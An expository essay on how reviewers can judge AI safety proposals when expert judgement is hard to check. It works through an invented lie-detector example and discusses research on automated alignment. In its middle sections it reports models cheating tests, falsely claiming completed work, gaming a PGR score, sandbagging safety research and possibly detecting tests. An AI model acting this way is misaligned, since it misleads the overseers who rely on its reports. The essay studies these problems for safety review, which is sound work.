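# Judging proposed AI safety methods where experts disagree and the reasoning is hard to follow

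## What a reviewer of a safety proposal has to judge, and why it is hard

AI safety research looks for methods that keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which tries to get a system to pursue what its developers and users want. Researchers who think they have found such a method put forward a safety proposal, which is a claim that the method will make a system behave safely, together with the argument and evidence for it. A reviewer, who may be a colleague, an outside scientist, an official at a government institute or an AI model, then has to judge whether the proposal is sound. The reviewer can err by accepting an unsound proposal (a false acceptance) or rejecting a sound one (a false rejection). In safety work, a false acceptance can do far more harm.

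The lie-detector proposal is an invented example. A team has built a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers while it writes an answer, and classifies the answer as a lie or not. The team produced a test set of honest and dishonest answers by instructing the model when to lie, and the detector classified 96% of them correctly. The team concludes that the detector will keep working on the next, more capable model, and that the company can therefore deploy that model with the detector running.

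The team chose which answers in the test set would be lies, so the reviewer can check each of the detector's outputs against a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that can be known independently of the reviewers' opinions. There is no ground truth for the conclusion. The lies in the test set were told on request, and a lie that a model tells for its own reasons may leave different traces. The more capable model may also represent things differently inside, so that a detector fitted to the old model picks up the wrong signal. And a model can do harm without lying. The 96% is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the property one cares about, and most of the reviewer's work is deciding how good a substitute it is.

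In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Recomputing the 96% from the detector's raw outputs is crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. People are very good at recognising a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone could write down the rule they use. The problem is with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One plausible example is judging what a detector's score on requested lies implies about a stronger model's unrequested lies.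 If reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more reviewers does not average out the mistakes.

Work that looks crisp also tends to contain hidden fuzzy judgements. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system attacks another to find its weaknesses. A person or an AI system has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret each run and present the results. The lie-detector team made a similar judgement when it decided what to count as a lie.

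### Why trial and error does not settle it

Most engineers can use imperfect proxies because they soon find out when one has misled them. Someone who wants a more capable language model trains one, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats the process. The corresponding signal for safety is whether a deployed system does harm, but nobody can give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm just to find out. Researchers rely instead on honesty tests, probes of internal activity such as the lie detector, and experiments with weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results bear on what a system would do if it could cause serious harm, which they cannot observe.

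Scientists have often made bad judgements of this sort. In the nineteenth century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, although Bowkis and colleagues say they lacked supporting evidence. They gave it up only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists can test their hypotheses comparatively easily, so over many rounds they threw out or revised the wrong ones. Psychologists find it much harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence, and repeated rounds of research correct errors less well in their field. Such a field can also get worse, and its members may be unable to tell whether most of its published work at a given moment is right or wrong.

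Slow feedback has done similar damage in medicine. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes a 2006 paper that helped establish the theory that a subtype of amyloid beta protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, but researchers cited the theory thousands of times, and it guided the field for nearly twenty years.

Wrongly accepting an AI safety proposal could put a harmful system into use before anyone finds the error, and if the system is powerful enough, the result could be a catastrophe. Physicists, by contrast, could be wrong about the aether for decades without doing much harm. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that safety research cannot rely on repeated attempts as physics did, and that the people and AI systems doing the hard-to-supervise parts must get them right the first time.

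The conclusion is about very capable systems, and trial and error is still quite useful for weaker ones. The same paper acknowledges that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" (quoted in Transformer). The lie-detector team can test its detector on the current model as often as it likes, but the team's claim is about the next model.

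### Is checking easier than finding?

A reviewer only has to assess the lie detector, not invent it, and much of the hope for safety research rests on that difference. The argument for this hope that people cite most often in this debate is Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI. He proposed handing most alignment research to AI systems so that people could concentrate on judging the output. The plan depends on his principle that "evaluation is easier than generation".

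The principle that checking work is easier than producing it is clearest in mathematics. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in the class that computer scientists call NP. A filled-in sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check. But most computer scientists believe that many NP problems have no quick method for finding a solution. Outside mathematics, Leike notes that spectators can tell which side is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they could not build.

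Leike's evidence closest to the reviewer's job comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had separate committees judge the same submissions. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet the committees agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and 94% of the time on accepting the papers with the highest ratings. This agreement is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, and two committees can share a mistake. Leike himself claims only that reviewing is easier than writing when the task is to produce a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and such a paper can still be incorrect.

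He also lists exceptions, several of which closely resemble safety proposals. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, so the market fills with poor products. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a human evaluator who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. If a reviewer is afraid to run suspect code, rewriting it from scratch may take less work than finding the fault.

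The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the exceptions are the normal case. Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The client does not know enough to see that the request makes no sense. He also could not tell a real expert from a fraud, or a real solution from one that only looked right to him. Wentworth argues that people who delegate alignment research to an AI system would be in the same position.

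Wentworth's main illustration applies almost unchanged to the lie detector. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's internals correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anybody, and the boss decides that they can trust the answer. A perfect lie detector would also have found no deception. But the answer was unrelated to the action's results, and no search for lies would have revealed that. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler. He adds that people cannot fix a failure they do not notice, so further attempts do not help. Partial knowledge does help, because a client who understands somewhat more will generally miss somewhat less.

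Wentworth sees the same problem in ordinary shopping. His *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5 despite a basic flaw. Its only hose blows hot air out of the window, so warm air from outside leaks into the room to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air and do not think about the leak. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with far more confidence in checking, disagreed with him about how bad such machines are, and Wentworth ran a test with predictions registered in advance. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that a second hose helped much less than either man had expected, by the registered measure. Wentworth also found that the measure had mostly missed what he meant it to measure, even though he was testing a household appliance that he could switch on and off at will. He preferred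 another analysis of the data, but warned readers to be suspicious of it because he had not registered it.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. One reply beneath Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) objects that "easier than producing" does not mean "easy". It argues that a refrigerator's hidden faults count against buying it only if building a better one would be easier than noticing the faults. This is a fair defence of delegation, but a reviewer who must approve or reject a proposal needs more, since the lie detector could be ten times easier to assess than to invent and still be too hard to assess. Wentworth argues in the same discussion that a single property that people need for their survival and cannot easily verify is enough to block the delegation.

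Leike's principle seems most reliable when a solution comes with its own test, such as a formal proof that a program can check line by line or a product that people can try safely. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also treats some parts of alignment research as easier to evaluate than others. Wentworth's objection applies when the reviewer must already know which property to examine. It is stronger when a method must work in every situation and its author can choose where to hide a fault. In the lie-detector proposal, Leike's principle applies to the arithmetic behind the 96%, while Wentworth's objection applies to the step from this model's lies to the next model's.

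Much alignment research consists of steps like that one. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* recalls that people in 2021 were confused about whether Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky, another long-standing writer on AI risk, was right about how fast AI would advance. Both sides made reasonable points. If AI-written research consists of arguments like these, grading it may be only slightly easier than writing it.

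Leike's first answer is that reviewers should reject whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate, which guards against false acceptances but causes more false rejections. This rule is workable as long as some adequate proposal is simple enough to pass. His second answer is that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would face the same problem, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. That is correct, but it shows only that the consequences would be bad if judging were that hard.

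### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot

The question becomes more pressing as AI systems write more of the proposals. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents research how to make the next generation of agents safe. This research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely a system is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which does the same research for its successor. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not pursuing a goal they hide from their developers. Even then, it argues, the research could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Human research has such errors too, but the paper gives five reasons to expect them to be harder to find in the work of AI systems.

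One difficulty is that AI systems are optimised for approval. Developers train them partly on human judgements of their output, so training penalises the errors that reviewers catch, which become rarer, but not the errors they miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a batch of research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80, and that training then removes nine tenths of the catchable errors and none of the others. The next batch contains 28 errors, of which reviewers catch 8. The work has improved and reviewers find far fewer errors, but they now catch only 29% of the errors present, down from 80%, and still miss 20.

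Current models show the tendency this argument relies on. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, the organisation's chief scientist, told Transformer that training by reward discourages a model from pointing out faults in its own work, because it would lose reward for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers. On coding tasks that have no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. All of these are errors that somebody caught, so they show that models produce misleading work but not how much of it reviewers miss.

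AI systems may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, and a reviewer who has only worked with humans might not think to look for them. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Others could be harder to notice, since models can recognise the author of a text from subtle clues and might use clues no reviewer would check to detect that they are being tested.

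Correlated errors and a large volume of work make each other worse. Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training methods and data will tend to share errors, so ten papers that agree may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Agents also write quickly, so a safety assessment could come to depend on much more work than any human group would produce. That would leave more places for a shared assumption to go unnoticed and put reviewers under pressure to get through it all.

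The fifth and last reason is that people may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. If a system is far more capable than people, a method for controlling it might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on rules of thumb that an AI system has drawn from more data than anyone could read. Leike discusses a similar case, in which a model predicts biological processes very well and designs a drug but cannot explain why the drug works. People could run trials, but the trials would miss a side effect that takes many years to appear.

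All of this rests on argument. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written alignment research, and they present their conclusion as a possibility. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, which argues along similar lines, proposed giving safety researchers faulty outputs without warning to see whether they caught the flaws. Its author now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form.

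One reply to this argument is that reviewers will know AI-written research is unreliable, even if they can't say where the faults are, and will trust it less. A million AI-written papers might then change opinion only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, and the harm would be wasted effort more than false confidence. This seems right for reviewers who are free to wait. It helps less when a company has a model ready and a large body of favourable evidence, because somebody must then decide how much less to trust that evidence, and that judgement is also hard to supervise.

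In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that other fields also have trouble evaluating AI-written work. The trouble slows the automation of research into more capable AI, and anyone who wants to make money from automated research has a reason to solve it. But Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions may come too late to help.

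A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* accepts that nobody can yet test safety methods on models reliably smarter than people, but thinks today's models are capable and well aligned enough to monitor the next generation. Redwood Research disputes this claim about today's models. The proposal also has the same structure as the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which each generation of models is used to judge whether the next can be trusted, so it raises the same question of who checks the evidence at each step.

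A more technical reply comes from engineers who verify physical machines such as self-driving cars. They measure coverage by listing the situations that matter, recording which ones the tests have exercised, and continuing to search for kinds of situation missing from the list. This turns part of what looks like one large, vague judgement into a set of ordinary checks. A reviewer of the lie detector could use such a list to find, for example, that the test set contains no lies of omission or no lies told over a long conversation. The reviewer still could not tell from the list whether a 96% test score means anything for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

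## Sorting the claims in a proposal by how each can be checked

A list of tested situations leaves out any untested claims that a proposal rests on. A reviewer can find these claims by working backwards from the conclusion and listing everything that has to be true for it to follow. Some of them will not appear in the proposal because the team took them for granted.

The reviewer then asks what could settle each claim. A measurement is enough if existing data directly show the answer. A formal proof is enough if the claim follows from stated assumptions by steps that anyone can verify. An experiment can settle a claim that predicts the effect of a change. If none of these is available, people can only argue about the claim.

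The conclusion of the lie-detector proposal needs at least four claims:

| Claim | What could settle it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The detector classifies 96% of the test answers correctly | Measurement: run the detector on the stored answers again and count | The team corrects the figure |
| The test set really contains lies | Experiment, in part: ask the model the same questions without telling it to lie, to see whether it knows the truth. Argument for the rest: whether saying something false on request is lying | The 96% describes how well the detector picks up something else, such as an instruction to play a part |
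| The detector will keep working on the next, more capable model | Experiment for requested lies, once that model exists. At present, only argument for lies the model tells for its own reasons | The detector misses lies and nobody notices |
| A working detector justifies deployment | Argument, with some measurements as inputs | The company deploys a model that does harm the detector cannot prevent |

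No claim in the table needs a formal proof, but mathematics can give a margin of sampling error for the 96% accuracy figure. If the team drew 1,000 test answers at random, that margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. But it only applies to further answers from the same source, and the team's conclusion is about a different model.

A reviewer can judge how much each claim matters by supposing it is false and checking how much of the team's case survives. The case would be slightly weaker if the true accuracy were 93%, but it would fail entirely if the detector stopped working on the next model. So the claim that a reviewer could check in an afternoon matters least. This is probably common in safety proposals, since teams have to test on weaker models and in harmless settings. If the team claimed only that its detector spots lies the current model was told to tell,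 the accuracy figure would matter most.

Working backwards also turns up questions the team never raised. Whether a working detector justifies deployment depends partly on how often the model lies. Suppose the detector is wrong about 4% of lies and 4% of honest answers, and the deployed model lies once in every 1,000 answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the detector flags 96 of the 100 lies along with 3,996 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 43 is real. The company needs a way to handle the false alarms and needs to know how much harm the four missed lies could do. It can measure the false alarms, but people will have to argue about how much harm is acceptable.

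### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith similarly sorts whole areas of research by how people can evaluate them.

He calls the easiest kind "number go up", where researchers have a precise score and try to improve it. The standard example is the error a language model makes in predicting internet text. Some safety research also works this way, as when a team tries to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks.

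In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data or which experiment to run next. Biologists and physicists have still made steady progress and reached wide agreement. Carlsmith attributes this to their ability to keep collecting data on the thing they study, and to people being fairly good at telling whether mathematics is correct. Fields seem weaker to him where researchers lack these advantages, as when economists cannot run controlled experiments. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, including an experiment in which language models trained on insecure code became misaligned more generally. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can inspect and alter a model's internals directly and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

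Conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate because people can think and argue about it but can't settle who is right by experiment or proof. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates. A forecast has a correct answer, but it arrives too late for anyone who has to judge the forecast now. The category depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it with experiments and mathematics.

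He thinks people have a fairly poor record of evaluating conceptual research. Philosophers often agree about which work is good but still disagree about the answers, and he sees even this disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

By this division, the lie detector's accuracy is a number to raise, and normal science can test whether it catches requested lies in a new model. Whether it would catch unrequested lies, and whether that would justify deployment, are conceptual questions for now. Carlsmith accepts that some conceptual work is unavoidable, because even with plenty of experimental evidence, somebody has to combine the results into an estimate of the risk.

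A question can also move from one category to another. Researchers discussed deceptive AI systems in theory for years before models became capable enough for them to test some of the ideas. Such a change helps a reviewer only if the test becomes possible before the decision is due.

Carlsmith's plan for automating alignment research starts with experimental work, because people can evaluate the results. AI researchers would then run large numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, and people would use the improved methods to judge conceptual research by AI systems. In one such experiment, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. If they succeeded, people could be more confident using the same method on research they could not judge alone.

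Researchers could also study how models carry over what they learn from easy problems to harder ones. They would train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can grade. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but its last step, like that of the lie-detector proposal, goes from cases people can check to cases they cannot. Carlsmith acknowledges that the method fails with a scheming model, which could do honest work on the problems people can grade and cheat on the others. He also acknowledges that experiments on evaluation are hardest to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because correct answers are scarce there.

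### Two objections to the division

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, called the three categories "an unnecessary distraction" in a comment on the essay. He thinks it matters more where a piece of work falls on a single scale from easy to hard to verify. He says some biologists can work out from hints which theory is right, then gather more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers cannot do this, he argues, so bad ideas survive in their field, and the people who hold them can rise to senior positions and hire others like themselves.

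Carlsmith replied that he accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to be clear about what makes something easy to verify. He thought experiments and formal methods were among the most important factors. His answer is more useful to a reviewer, who can try to design an experiment if a claim lacks one but has no obvious next step after learning only that the claim is hard to verify.

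John Wentworth objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. He had tried to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Wentworth believes the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that the researchers wrongly assumed reabsorption cleared it. Repeating the two kinds of experiment would have given the same two answers, so finding the mistake required someone to ask whether the experiments measured the right thing.

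Carlsmith agreed that normal science needs plenty of this kind of thinking. But he would still call this case normal science, because biologists can probably test the explanation once somebody has suggested it. Wentworth objected that he can usually verify an AI system's claim that a paper has missed an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that this problem is not special to safety research, since someone who asks an AI system for a better model design has much the same one. Wentworth roughly agreed, though he expected the solution might need very different methods from today's.

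Both men are right about the lie detector. If a colleague suspects the detector has only learned to recognise instructions to lie, they can propose an experiment to find out. But no experiment can show that the reviewer's list of claims is complete, and the false claim could be one the reviewer left out.

### What each number in the weak-to-strong study supports

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents research weak-to-strong supervision, an alignment problem in which researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system more capable than they are.

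The researchers scored each method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's judgements. The ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

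The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000.

These two figures support the claim that agents can raise this particular score, with these two small models, far above what two people achieved in a week. They are weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers, since the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The 0.97 is also probably too high an estimate of how the method would do on new data, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose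 between versions of a method.

Even with a score as precise as PGR, people had to check what it was measuring, because some agents found ways to raise it without solving the problem. They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score went up, to learn which answers were correct. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On programming tasks, where the model had to predict whether code was correct, agents simply ran the code. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating but had predicted none of these tricks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

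Whether the methods work on other kinds of task is a separate claim. The researchers tried the two best methods from the chat task on mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and its programming score was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. This is evidence that it works beyond chat. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on guesses the strong model made before any training, which were much poorer for code.

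The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and got an improvement of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated that description. The technical report names a different method, one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If the technical report is right, the production test shows only that one of the better methods brought no measurable gain in a single trial, and it is not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect the result was due to the very simple way they read the production model's preferences.

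Safety reviewers will be most interested in the claim that such methods would help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but no figure in the study tests it. The argument for it depends on how closely a person judging a far more capable system resembles a small model judging a larger one, and people's mistakes may be quite different from a small model's. Anthropic says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It also hopes that methods that work across many subjects could be used to train agents to judge fuzzier research, much as Carlsmith proposed. For that, the methods would have to carry over to new subjects and models, and the study's results on this were mixed.

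### Ten failures with benchmarks of their own

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested more thoroughly whether results carried over. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the fault out of a small open model.

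The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gain from training as a fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate AI monitor checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

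The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents. On all ten faults, models trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better on this hidden benchmark than the untrained model. When agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is a good reason to distrust a safety proposal that relies on a single test. The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. An AI auditing tool called Petri then generated new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with the trained models. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, although an AI model did the judging.

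This is experimental evidence that a safety method can carry over to a larger model, which is more than the lie-detector team has. But the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the evidence is far from covering the most capable systems. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

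Chen and colleagues' claim that the methods largely preserve general ability needs similar care. They rejected a method only if the model's score on one of three ability tests fell clearly outside the range of statistical error. The tests were small enough that a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

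For comparison with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can search quickly once people have given them a score to raise.

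In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to the generation-by-generation plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. However, Petri was not an independent test here, as it had been with the smaller models, because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score itself.

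Such agents cannot work on a fault until someone builds a benchmark for it. In the November 2026 post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, LessWrong contributor frmsaul (2026) proposed a large collection of safety-research tasks with numerical scores. The collection, which does not exist yet, would show researchers which tasks they can hand to which models, and it might expose a model that deliberately does poor safety research. A model has already done this, according to an OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra that the post cites.

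frmsaul does not expect tasks like these to cover the whole of safety research. People would still have to decide which scores are worth raising, work out how a system might come to do harm, and make sense of surprising results. The post also gives an example of a problem that is hard to turn into a score at all, which is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The lie-detector proposal depends on exactly that claim, so its reviewer will have to rely on somebody's judgement.

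## Deciding whose judgement to trust when expertise cannot be tested

People normally choose an expert by past results. A patient can ask how many of a surgeon's operations succeeded. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting which safety methods will work on systems far more capable than people, since no such systems exist yet. But the company with the lie detector still needs advice. Suppose a manager there who knows little about safety research asks two specialists whether the detector will keep working on the next model. One expects it to work, and the other expects it to fail.

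In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice, without becoming an expert, could have good grounds for choosing between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

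The manager can listen to the specialists argue but cannot check most of what they say about the model's internals. Goldman thinks the exchange is still informative. If one specialist rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, which practised debaters and coached witnesses can also give. Unanswered objections are easy to find in AI safety, where researchers often argue in public, and relying on them is not circular, because the manager can notice them without trusting anyone. But they are weak evidence, and probably weaker still when an AI system wrote the arguments after training that rewarded it for convincing people.

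Counting how many other experts agree looks more solid, but Goldman shows that extra agreement can be worth nothing. Let H be the claim that the detector will keep working. If reviewer X endorses H, the manager's confidence should change according to this ratio:

P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)

If reviewer Y endorses H as well, the manager multiplies by another ratio:

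P(Y endorses H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, if X does and H is false)

When Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so Y's opinion adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose reviewer X endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement is then four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, so a manager who began at 50% should move to 80%. If Y is equally accurate, worked independently and also endorses the claim, the two endorsements together are 16 times as likely if the claim is true, and the manager should move to 94%. If Y simply endorses whatever X endorses, the manager should stay at 80%, even after hearing from a hundred more reviewers like Y. Y can study X's reasons and still add evidence, provided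 Y looks for faults X had not considered and would have dissented on finding one.

Goldman doubts that a novice can assume even this much independence, because people in one field often take their opinions from the same few sources. AI safety seems to have this problem. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, complains that without agreed measures of progress, a small group of thought leaders effectively guides the field. Reviewers are even less independent when they are copies of one AI model.

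Goldman sees credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can check the 96%, because the examiners' methods have produced systems that visibly work. Examiners have no similar grounds for certifying anyone's judgement about lies that a future model tells for its own reasons. If a prominent safety researcher vouches for one of the specialists, the manager has to ask why that researcher's judgement is good, and the likely answer is that other prominent researchers think so.

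Information about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may come from companies paying for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well. A manager can find out who employs each specialist and who would profit from the deployment. But many of the people who know a company's model best work for that company, and independent researchers may need their method to look promising, or the danger to look serious, to win their next grant. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to outsiders when competing for money. A novice can hardly detect such a bias by asking other members of the field.

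Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. So a novice can recognise an astronomer's expertise by checking whether such predictions come true, without learning any astronomy. Astronomers who have proved themselves can then vouch for others, so credentials can rest on more than mutual approval. Safety researchers can build similar records on questions that experiments soon answer. But they have no record on the claim that divides the two specialists, so the manager can check only whether each of them knows the existing evidence and the main opinions about it. Goldman counts this knowledge as expertise in a weak sense, since a person can have it and still be wrong about the main question.

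### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018) defines a cognitive island as a field in which people need expertise of their own to recognise it in others. A field is an island if it has no test whose result an outsider can understand and no links to another field that has such a test.

Most fields fail at least one condition for being an island. Drivers can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car. Few people can follow aeronautical engineering, but planes rarely crash, so outsiders have reason to trust the profession and its licences. Particle physics has no such test of its own, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and outsiders can see that the engineers' reactors run. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality, art and perhaps philosophy.

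Outsiders can check much of AI safety, for example by seeing whether a known jailbreak still works on a chatbot after a fix. Forecasts about much more capable systems are closer to being an island, a field whose experts outsiders cannot test. These forecasts can't be tested until the systems exist, and their link to machine learning helps less than it seems to. A reactor would not run if the physics behind it were badly wrong, but today's chatbots would work just as well if every theory about how a superhuman system might deceive people were false. Nguyen suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a field that is nearly an island, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders found very hard to check.

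Some philosophers have argued that expert advice is useless when expertise cannot be tested, because anyone able to recognise an expert would not need one. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are neither complete novices nor faultless experts. A researcher may notice that a colleague keeps raising objections she had missed and finds convincing once she has thought about them. This gives her a reason to think the colleague knows more than she does. She may also trust a colleague on a question she cannot judge because he has been sensible on related questions that she can judge.

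However, she makes all these assessments with her own judgement. If it is mostly sound, her advisers will improve it, but if it is badly wrong, she will be impressed by people who share her mistakes. Their agreement will make her more confident, and she will use the same faulty judgement to choose her next advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can trap a careful and honest person, because on an island there is nothing outside her own judgement to show her the mistake. In the lie-detector team, a leader who was sure that all lying leaves the same trace might think a reviewer was perceptive for suggesting a better way to measure that trace, and think another was confused for doubting that there was a single trace.

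Nguyen also concludes that an island cannot have a credential that everyone accepts, because people who disagree about the subject will disagree about who is good at it. In AI safety, if a company and a regulator disagree about how dangerous the next model is, they may likewise be unable to agree on a panel to settle the question.

### When experience makes intuition reliable

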